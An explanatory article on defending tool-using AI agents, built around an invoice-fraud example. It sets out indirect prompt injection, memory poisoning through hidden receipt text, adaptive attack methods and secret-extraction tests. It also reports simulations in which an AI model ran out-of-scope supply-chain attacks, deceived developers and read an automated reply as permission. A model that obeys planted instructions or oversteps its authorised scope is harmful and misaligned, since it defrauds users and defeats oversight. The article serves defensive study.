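# Layered defence for AI agents: checking planned actions, responding to anomalies and protecting internal messages

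## What is a tool-using agent made of, and where can it go wrong?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model by itself only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can act because the software treats some of that text as requests to search the web, open a file, send an email or make a payment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

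When a chatbot misreads a document, a person can still ignore its wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may send a payment before anyone can check it. Developers therefore protect agents mainly by checking the actions the model proposes before they run, monitoring the agent while it works, and securing the messages its parts exchange. How much these protections can do depends on what the agent is made of and where its mistakes come from.

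### One turn of the loop

An employee at a small firm asks an AI office assistant to pay the invoice that the paper supplier emailed this morning. The agent's software first assembles the context, which is all the text that the language model will read on this turn: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools, and any earlier conversation or stored notes that seem relevant. The language model, acting as planner, reads the context and writes the next step. Here the step is a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. This one searches the mailbox using the supplier's name and today's date. The software parses the call, runs the search and appends the email to the context. The planner then reads the longer context and proposes another step, perhaps a lookup in the accounts system.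 The loop continues until the planner signals that the task is complete or the agent reaches its step limit.

Pirch and colleagues write this cycle as a short algorithm with two features that matter for security. The first is a gap between proposal and execution. The planner only produces text and has no direct access to the mailbox or the bank. Other code determines whether to carry out what the text proposes. An action check is any test of a proposed tool call or plan before it runs, and it takes place in this gap.

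The other, less helpful feature is that everything the agent learns ends up in the same context, so the supplier's email lies next to the employee's request and the developer's instructions. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of the open-source OpenClaw-type agents they examined mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. People run these assistants on their own computers and extend them with third-party add-ons. Developers commonly add security guidance to the standing instructions, but it works only if the model follows it, and text that arrives later can override it.

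### Memory, sub-agents and the protocols between them

A context has a maximum length and disappears when the session ends, so agents also keep memory. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep lasting lessons and daily notes in separate text files, and the software condenses older material when the context fills up. A false statement that gets into these files can outlast the conversation that introduced it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains that this is hard to catch because planting the statement looks like a normal write to memory, using it later looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. If the office assistant saves a wrong bank account as the supplier's current one, next month's payment also goes to the wrong account, even though nobody has opened the original email since.

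Larger systems divide the work among several agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, routes parts of a task to specialised sub-agents that share short-term memory with it. In the office, the assistant that talks to the employee is the orchestrator, and it hands payments to a sub-agent that holds the bank credentials. The agent that reads strangers' emails therefore cannot itself move money. However, the payments sub-agent may never receive the email, only a tidy request from the orchestrator it has been set up to obey, so it has less information with which to detect a problem.

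Two standards carry much of this traffic. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data. It carries descriptions of what each server offers, the agent's calls with their arguments, and the results. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that runs the agent keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs.

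Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), it carries tasks, messages about those tasks, the finished products, and a card that describes an agent and how to reach it. Neither agent learns the other's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional software faced a similar problem with databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a careless program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers learned to send the command and the field's contents separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as explaining that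 inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model takes in one sequence of tokens and continues it, and nothing in that process prevents text supplied as data from acting as an instruction.

Developers wrap each passage in the model's input in role tags, which identify it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to rank conflicting instructions by source. The training helps, but models learn only a tendency to follow this ranking, which *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes as a behavioural expectation, "not an architectural guarantee". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers moved an instruction from one role to another and often got the same output, which suggests that models respond to how a passage reads as well as to its label.

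*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that perfect prevention of prompt injection is mathematically impossible in architectures without enforced separation between control and data. Before processing a token, such a model converts it into a list of numbers, its embedding, and it does this in the same way and into the same space for instructions and data. The paper does not estimate how often attacks succeed or rule out that code outside the model could block the resulting action. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists such outside enforcement among the possible remedies, along with blocks of text that the model could read but never obey. It treats role labels and warnings as useful practice that creates no hard boundary.

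Indirect prompt injection exploits the missing boundary. The attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and relies on the planner to follow them. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the user. According to Chu, an agent should give most weight to its developer, then to the organisation that deploys it, then to its user, and least to material from its surroundings, but most implementations implicitly give tool results high authority. Chu finds this inversion behind every attack on tool use in the survey. A single author classified the attacks, so the finding is better treated as a useful way to organise the cases than as a measurement.

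The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. The office assistant fits this description well because it can get the payment made for the person who wrote the email, who cannot instruct the firm's bank.

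### Three sources of harm

The most familiar source of trouble is an outside attacker. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways into agent systems, separates attackers who address the agent directly from those who only control something it will read, and lists unauthorised transactions among their goals. The second kind of attack is very easy to attempt, because anyone can send an email.

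Harm can also come from a component the agent depends on. Dehghantanha's examples include a malicious plugin and a hijacked outside service that keeps responding through its usual channel. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious third-party add-ons for OpenClaw. In the office example, the accounts lookup could return a genuine invoice with an altered account number. A scan of incoming mail would find nothing, because the email itself might be legitimate.

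An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. The planner may confuse two suppliers, pay the same invoice twice, or settle every open invoice when the employee asked for one. It may split a payment in two to get under a limit, which completes the task in a way nobody authorised. Chu notes that small deviations at each step of a long plan can add up to a large one, and gives a separate class to gradual drift, where there is no planted text to find. There is less evidence about these failures than about attacks. Chu's survey of 116 papers found no benchmark that tests for such drift, so its frequency is largely unknown.

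These distinctions matter when choosing a defence. A filter that looks for malicious text will miss a mistake the planner makes without being attacked, and verifying who sent a message does not help if the sender is compromised. Checking the action covers more cases, because a payment to the wrong account is wrong whatever led to it. This is partly why Pirch and colleagues advise treating the language model as completely untrusted and building security that holds whatever the model produces.

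### An invoice with a changed bank account

Now suppose a criminal has got into the paper supplier's mailbox. In the morning's email, the criminal refers to a real invoice for £8,200, says the supplier has changed banks and asks the firm to pay into a new account. The assistant reads the email, finds the invoice in the accounts system and sees that the amount matches. It then asks the payments sub-agent to pay the supplier £8,200 at the new account, and the sub-agent prepares the transfer. The supplier, the debt and the amount are genuine, and only the account number is false.

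The firm could still stop the payment at several points:

1. When the email enters the context, the software can attach an information-flow label, a tag recording that the text came from outside and how far to trust it. The tag then follows the account number wherever the agent uses it.
2. When the assistant proposes to delegate the payment, an action check can compare the account with the one in the supplier's record and refuse if they differ.
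3. When the request reaches the payments sub-agent, the receiving software can verify who sent it and ask for the account number's provenance, the record of where it came from and what has handled it.
4. When the sub-agent proposes the bank transfer, another action check can hold the payment until an employee has telephoned the supplier on a known number.
5. At any time before the transfer runs, a monitor can read the trajectory, the sequence of steps, tool calls and results so far, and suspend the agent because a never-used account has gone from an email to a payment request within a minute.

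Once the bank has executed the transfer, the firm can only try to recover the money.

The planted sentence need not look like an attack, because suppliers do change banks and announce it in emails like this one. The criminal could leave out the instruction to pay and just state the new account details, and then even a perfect detector of hidden commands would find none. Refusing every change of account would stop the fraud, but it would also leave some honest suppliers unpaid. A defence can err by missing fraud or by blocking honest changes, and an evaluation has to count both kinds of error.

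### Counting failures

The figures in this table all come from one imaginary test of the office assistant. Testers send 200 emails with planted account numbers. The planner proposes paying the planted account in 50 cases, and a single action check then examines those proposals.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempted attacks that reach their goal | 4 of 200 emails lead to a payment: 2% |
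| Miss rate | Share of harmful actions that a layer lets through | The check passes 4 of 50 harmful payments: 8% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless actions that a layer flags | The check stops 30 of 1,000 honest payments: 3% |
| Static attack | An attack fixed in advance | The same 200 emails, never revised: 2% succeed |
| Adaptive attack | An attack revised in the light of how the defence responds | Testers rewrite the blocked emails, and 60 of 200 now succeed: 30% |

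The attack success rate measures the whole system, while the miss rate measures one layer of it. In the example, the attack success rate is lower than the miss rate because the planner did not act on 150 of the emails, so the check never had to handle them. A planner that acted on more of these emails would raise the attack success rate even if the check stayed the same. When a planner makes mistakes without an attacker, there are no attempted attacks to count, so the miss rate is more useful.

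Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most of the actions a check stops can be legitimate, because legitimate actions vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 10,000 proposed payments reach the check in a year and 10 of them are fraudulent, the check catches about 9 of those and also stops roughly 300 legitimate payments. An employee who reviews the stopped payments will find that about 97 in 100 are fine, and may start approving them without much thought. Pirch and colleagues warn of this approval fatigue, which malicious add-ons can exploit.

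The gap between the table's last two rows is, if anything, modest compared with other results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites tests from 2025 in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded at rates approaching 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A low attack success rate therefore means little without knowing whether the attackers were allowed to try again.

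## What does a layered defence for an agent look like?

The firm has several chances to stop the fraudulent payment, and none of them is certain to work. Security engineers call this approach defence in depth, a term borrowed from military planning, where a defender prepares successive lines instead of relying on one. A company might combine a firewall, staff accounts with limited access, and backups, so that an intruder who gets past the firewall still cannot read everything or destroy the only copy of its data. Each layer is meant to catch what another misses, but the same trick may defeat both.

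The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) recommends layered defence for agents. It wrote its guidance with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies want overlapping controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, including tool calls.

### Three older principles

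Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems sets out principles that largely determine where to put the layers and how strict to make them. Three of these principles matter most for agents.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access, every time, with no way round the check. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to every interface that can change an agent's state or behaviour, including memory and plugins as well as tool calls. A careful check on the office assistant's payment tool achieves little if the assistant can also pay through the bank's website in a browser. Reusing an earlier permission decision also breaks the rule. ASD's ACSC describes a support agent that keeps using permission decisions stored at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the stored approvals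 still give access to account functions that should need a fresh check for each request.

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task requires. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a software-update agent broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends granting access for the duration of one task, or for a fixed time where that is impractical. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions the agent may take.

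Refusal by default means the system denies anything not explicitly allowed. The firm can list the accounts its suppliers use, but it can't list every account a criminal might open. Microsoft applies the principle to every tool call, data access and outside connection. ASD's ACSC extends it to doubtful cases, in which the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The system also blocks legitimate actions that nobody foresaw, so an honest supplier with a new bank has to wait.

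### The stack, from incoming text to the audit log

A full set of layered defences for the office assistant could look like this. The sandbox in the third row is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach.

| Layer | What it does | A failure it catches | A failure it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Filters incoming text and labels it by source | An email containing a recognisable hidden command | A false account number in an ordinary business email |
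| Action checks | Test each proposed tool call or plan before it runs | A payment to an account that differs from the supplier's record | A payment that matches a record someone has already falsified |
| Permissions and sandboxing | Limit the tools, files and networks the agent can reach | The email-reading agent trying to log in to the bank | Misuse of access that the task really needs |
| Monitoring | Looks for unusual patterns in the trajectory | A large payment split into several small ones | One harmful payment that looks routine |
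| Protected messages | Verify the sender and reveal any alteration | A forged request to the payments sub-agent | A genuine request from an orchestrator that an attacker has misled |
| Logs and human review | Record what happened and put serious actions before a person | An irreversible payment that no employee expected | A bad payment that a hurried reviewer approves |

Chu recommends a similar minimum, plus controls on memory, and lists a main weakness for each kind of defence. Filters miss attacks that depend on meaning, signatures do not help when the signer is compromised, and human review gets worse as the number of cases rises.

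The email about the changed bank account contains no hidden command, so the input filter lets it through. The action check then stops the payment because the account doesn't match the supplier's record.

Suppose the criminal wrote a week earlier, and the assistant updated the supplier's record from that email. The account in the payment request now matches the record, so the action check passes the payment. The payments sub-agent has permission to pay suppliers, and £8,200 is below its limit. The orchestrator's signature on the request is genuine. A monitor that covers earlier sessions might still flag this as the first payment to a recently changed account. A fixed rule could also require an employee to review every first payment to an account. The employee would uncover the fraud by telephoning the supplier on a known number, but would miss it by only comparing the request with the accounts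 system, because the action check relied on the same false record.

Logs help the firm find out afterwards where the number came from and which other invoices it paid to that account, but they may be incomplete. Chu cites a benchmark in which, under normal operating conditions, every agent framework tested lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to reconstruct what caused an action.

### How the layers can inform one another

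A layer can also pass on information that makes another layer more useful. The three central layers (action checks, monitoring and protected messages) can be connected this way.

Once an action check has approved a plan, the monitor can compare the agent's behaviour with it. For the invoice, the approved plan might be to search the mailbox, look up the invoice and request one payment. If the assistant then edits the supplier's record, the monitor can raise an alarm without a general definition of suspicious behaviour. Deng and colleagues propose a related baseline, in which the system fixes a record of the validated configuration at start-up and audits everything the agent does later against it. An approved plan is more specific because it describes one task. However, if the plan includes a harmful step by mistake, the monitor will also treat that step as normal.

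Messages between agents can include the source of their data, which the action check can then use. When the orchestrator asks the payments sub-agent for a transfer, the request can include a label showing that the account number came from an outside email. The sub-agent's software can then refuse or hold the transfer, even though the sub-agent never saw the email. Deng and colleagues recommend passing such trust labels downstream for this reason. The label has to stay with the data at every step. If the assistant copies the number into the supplier's record without its label, next week's request will list the firm's own accounts as the source.

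An alarm can reduce what the agent is allowed to do. ASD's ACSC recommends setting rules in advance that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the office assistant might be blocked from requesting payments but still be able to read invoices. A false alarm would interrupt legitimate work, so the monitor's error rate also affects how useful the agent is.

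These connections are sensible, but there is little evidence for them. Deng and colleagues demonstrate attacks on OpenClaw and describe an architecture to counter them, but they do not test that architecture as a whole.

### Where the surveys draw the lines

Researchers who map agent security agree that no single layer is enough, but they divide the system differently. Deng and colleagues divide it by the stages of an agent's lifecycle, from start-up through input, inference and decision to execution. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide it by the steps of the agent's working loop, with validation where the agent takes in information, verification where it plans, safeguards where it acts, diagnostics where it reviews its results, and logging throughout. Both ways of dividing the system help a developer decide when a check should run.

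Other surveys are more useful before anyone designs the stack. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, reviewed 128 papers and described agents by seven features, including how far the agent can trust its inputs, how sensitive its data is and whether its memory lasts between sessions. They find that each increase in flexibility generally gives attackers more opportunities. The firm could therefore make its assistant safer by giving it a fixed procedure for invoices, before adding any new check.

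In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) sort threats by whether they come from inside the agent, from an outside attacker or from the agent's interactions. They consider defences centred on the language model well established, but research on the risks of agents interacting with one another still largely exploratory. The maps reflect this imbalance, since neither Deng and colleagues' list of threats nor Qi and colleagues' map of control points includes tampering with messages between agents.

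Deng and colleagues also mark which of their five layers address each of 15 threats. Ten threats, including prompt injection, memory poisoning and data theft, have only one layer marked, which seems at odds with their claim that the architecture provides redundant protection. The count may understate the real overlap, since a control on execution can block a payment without detecting the injected instruction that prompted it. Still, a developer cannot assume that five layers provide a second defence against each of these threats.

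### Seven layers and four time scales

Chu's map, which covers work up to April 2026, is the most detailed of these because it includes how long attacks take to cause harm. It divides an agent system into the foundation model, reasoning and planning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance. For each layer, it groups attacks by whether the harm comes within one call to the model, later in the same session or in a later session. A fourth category, not tied to sessions, covers gradual drift and hidden triggers built into the model during training.

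One of Chu's constructed cases shows how an attack can be spread across sessions. A customer sends a support agent a receipt containing tiny text, which tells the agent to remember to approve that customer's large refunds without verification. The agent saves the instruction. Six weeks later, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. A monitor that reads each session separately would miss the attack, because the first session looks like a routine support ticket and the second looks like a routine refund.

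To build the map, Chu searched four databases for work published since January 2021 and narrowed 1,634 records to 116 papers. Chu then sorted the defences into 15 kinds and recorded which layers and time scales each kind is claimed to cover. The table below gives the number of these claims.

| Layer | Same model call | Same session | Later session | Drift or hidden trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
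| Foundation model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning and planning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool execution | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ecosystem | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Seven of the 28 combinations have no claimed defence. Six are in the two right-hand columns, and the seventh is the foundation model within a single session.

 

A number in the table means only that a kind of defence is supposed to work there, which is why Chu calls the map an upper bound. The only entry for tool attacks that cause harm in a later session is human review, which copes badly with large numbers of cases. The entries for reasoning and planning in the first two columns depend on interpretability tools, which try to explain a model's output from its internal workings and cannot yet follow a run of many steps. None of the ten benchmarks in the survey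 tests the two right-hand columns, so those benchmarks provide no evidence of whether the defences claimed there work.

The zeros cover only published research, so companies may have defences they have not written about. Chu coded the papers alone and treats each cell's paper count as uncertain by at least one. The survey also states that three of the seven undefended combinations contain documented attacks, although it counts papers in six of them. Three looks too low, because some of the papers on hidden triggers in foundation models demonstrate attacks.

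Chu adds a formal argument for layering. If a defence reads only one layer's data, and an attack leaves no trace in that data, the defence gives the same result with or without the attack. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument's practical importance depends on how many defences are that narrow. Chu believes that most are. Provenance labels are one way to widen a defence, because they give the check on an action information about an input.

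### What governments and companies recommend

The Australian guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, the office assistant could prepare the supplier's payment, but an employee would send it. The guidance illustrates the risk with a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

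For deployed systems, ASD's ACSC recommends separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, and says agents should not have write access to logs. It also recommends that several agents approve any action of moderate consequence, and that a person also approve any action of high consequence.

Microsoft divides the defence into the model, a safety system of filters and logging, the application, and what the product tells its users. It considers the application decisive because it is the only layer that an agent's builders fully control. They can give each agent a narrow job and its own identity, and write the conditions for human review in code. If those conditions were left to the model, an attacker could use a malicious email to stop it from requesting review. The government agencies agree that designers or operators should decide when review is required. Microsoft is more confident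 than the agencies about giving agents autonomy in production, and it also sells security products for agents. Neither document measures how much its recommendations reduce successful attacks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler limit. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
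- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes things or communicates externally.

An assistant that reads suppliers' emails, opens the firm's accounts and makes payments has all three. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, such an agent should work under supervision, for example with human approval.

The firm might instead have one agent read email and another make payments. This satisfies the rule only if the paying agent does not receive the account number from the email as a trusted instruction. Otherwise, it is still acting on untrustworthy input. Memory creates a similar problem because the rule applies within a session, but a saved note can carry an attacker's text into the next one.

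The diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong. The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, but an agent can do harm without any injection. For example, an assistant that never reads outside email can still pay the same invoice twice.

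## Why check what the planner decides before it acts?

To stop the fraudulent payment, the firm could try to catch the criminal's email, train the planner to ignore it, or check the payment before it reaches the bank. An attacker can word an email in endless ways, so a filter will keep receiving messages unlike those its developers prepared for. Training makes a planner less likely to follow planted instructions but doesn't eliminate the risk. The proposed payment has a much more regular form than an email, with a payee, an account number and an amount. It is also the last thing the firm can inspect before the money leaves its account.

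This argument applies only to actions. If the assistant tells an employee that the supplier has changed banks, and the employee then makes the payment by hand, there is no tool call to check.

### The planner as an untrusted component

A system's "trusted computing base" is the set of parts its security depends on, and security engineers try to keep those parts few and predictable. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory as data, and it will then never run anything stored there as a program. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask whether anyone could build memory protection on a version of this feature that worked only with some probability. A developer who relies on the planner to refuse bad instructions is in a similar position. If a component correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can keep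 trying until an attempt succeeds.

Dehghantanha therefore describes the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before running it. The designer assumes that the planner may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and builds the system to limit the damage. Even if the office assistant handles thousands of invoices correctly, the rule about payments has to hold when it gets one wrong. The firm still depends on the planner for useful work, since a check can refuse a bad payment but can't find the right invoice.

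### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The best evidence for distrusting the planner comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They designed attacks specifically for each of 12 recent defences, most of which had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to make the model break its rules.

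The researchers used four kinds of attack, each of which repeatedly tries a text, checks the result and revises it. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would help. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones. Search attacks keep the best texts from a group and ask a model to vary them. The fourth kind came from people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

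| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks off parts of the text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted content | Above 95% for both defences tested; as low as 1% with static attacks |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign; 2% with static attacks |
| Detectors | A separate model classifies text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for three detectors, 71% for the fourth |
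| Hidden test | Compares the agent's behaviour with a second run unknown to the attacker | 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Both figures for MetaSecAlign come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents realistic tasks with tools such as email and banking. MetaSecAlign's training taught the model to resist the attacks in the benchmark and very little else. Anyone who chose this defence because of the 2% figure would have had almost no protection against a determined attacker.

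The detectors failed because many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business notes. A detector could not have flagged them without also flagging many honest messages, which is a concern for the firm too. The automated attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that real attackers may lack. However, the human participants also produced 123 successful injections in the strictest setting. Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited". They are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, but adding more of them did not solve the problem.

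Of the 12 defences, MELON is the closest to an action check. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and if the same tool call appears in both runs, it attributes the call to the retrieved content. The attacks evaded this check with text that triggered the harmful call only in the real run. Checking tool calls is therefore not enough if the verdict depends on how a model responds to the attacker's text.

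The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks. They also gave the attackers a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how much each defence took to break. The study is strong evidence against relying on the planner, but it doesn't show how well a rule layer would have done, because none of the 12 defences was a fixed rule about the arguments of a tool call.

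### Nine ways to guard a secret

A test from April 2026 did include a check by ordinary code, although the check examined a chatbot's replies and not an agent's actions. For *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token and a database ID, in a chatbot's system prompt and built an automated attacker to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five most successful and rewrote them based on the replies, for up to 500 rounds. Both the attacker and the chatbot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, from no protection to every defence combined.

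After 25 rounds, only the unprotected chatbot had leaked everything. In the longer runs, the input filter failed at round 39 and written security rules failed at round 49. Wrapping the user's text in tags lasted until round 84, ranking instructions by priority until round 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt until round 277. The attacker typically got almost nothing for a long time and then extracted nearly everything in a single round, so a short test would have made the defences look much stronger than they were.

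Only the two configurations with an output filter never leaked. This filter is code that withholds any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000.

The zero is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in code, the filter could have passed the reply and the scorer could have counted it as safe. The researchers acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. The test does show that an attacker who manipulates the model still cannot change how the filter compares text.

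When the researchers removed the output filter from the full combination of defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30, so none of the three secrets came out in readable form. The remaining defences held up better than the paper suggests when it says that every defence relying on the model "eventually broke".

Guarding a known secret is much easier than judging an action. The output filter can compare a reply with a complete list of what must not get out, without understanding the conversation. There is no such list of harmful payments. A tool call that pays £8,200 to a supplier can look the same as one that pays it to a criminal. To tell them apart, the check needs facts from outside the call, such as who owns the account, what the employee asked for and whether somebody has already paid the invoice.

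The firm can recover some of the filter's certainty by checking actions against a list. If a rule lets the assistant pay only accounts on a verified list of suppliers, no email can create an exception, so the rule is as reliable as the list. Many other actions, such as replying to a complaint or deleting old drafts, have no comparable list.

### Are newer models making this unnecessary?

Small models still follow planted instructions often, which strengthens the case for checking their actions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on two small models, using the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage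 points.

The researchers tested the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they selected from the vulnerable cases to save computing time. Part of the gap may come from that selection.

More training does not always help either. When He and colleagues added automatically generated attacks to a small model's training examples, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The generated examples mostly used two templates, and the model learned to recognise those.

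One paper argues that most defences examine text that the attacker can reword. The user's request stays the same however the attacker rewrites the injection, so it is a better basis for judging the next tool call. In the paper's trial on Qwen3-4B, one adaptive attack succeeded 57.5% of the time against the undefended model and 40.0% after training on attack examples. When the training also taught the model to reason about whether each call followed from the user's task, the rate fell to 27.5%. The full method kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. This supports checking actions against the task, but here the planner does the checking itself, so the protection still depends on the model behaving as it was trained to.

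The results for large models are much better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comparison from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. The comparison uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
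|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against it as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company is a neutral source, since Anthropic published the table's comparison of its own models with competitors' and OpenAI is describing its own product. The progress still looks real, so the success rates above 90% from 2025 are a poor guide to the best current models.

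Whether 2% is low enough depends on what the agent can do. If 1,000 criminals each made 15 attempts on the office assistant and the benchmark rate held, about 20 would succeed. A firm might accept that for an assistant that drafts replies, but probably not for one that makes payments.

The rate can also vary greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attempts by an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards.

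A new version of a model can also be worse than the last in some respects. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in GPT-6.2 and adjusted the models in response. Jailbreaks differ from injections, but a developer who relies on trained resistance to either has to test it again with each release, whereas a rule in the payment software stays the same when the firm changes its model.

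### Acting out of scope without an attacker

An agent can exceed its task without any planted instruction, so the case for checking actions would remain even if models ignored every one. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published simulations in which OpenAI models attacked software outside the scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model carried out a full supply-chain attack: GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra's methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and placing malicious code in open-source projects.

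AISI tested Astra before its release and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. The test involved no live systems. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. It still thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

AISI then reworded the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

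An action check written in code, outside the model, could handle both problems. It could compare each network address with the list of permitted targets and accept an approval only if a person had entered it through a separate channel. The planner's interpretation of an ambiguous reply would then not affect whether an action was approved.

OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The tests were different, so both results may be correct, but a developer who relied on the 0% would not have expected Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulations.

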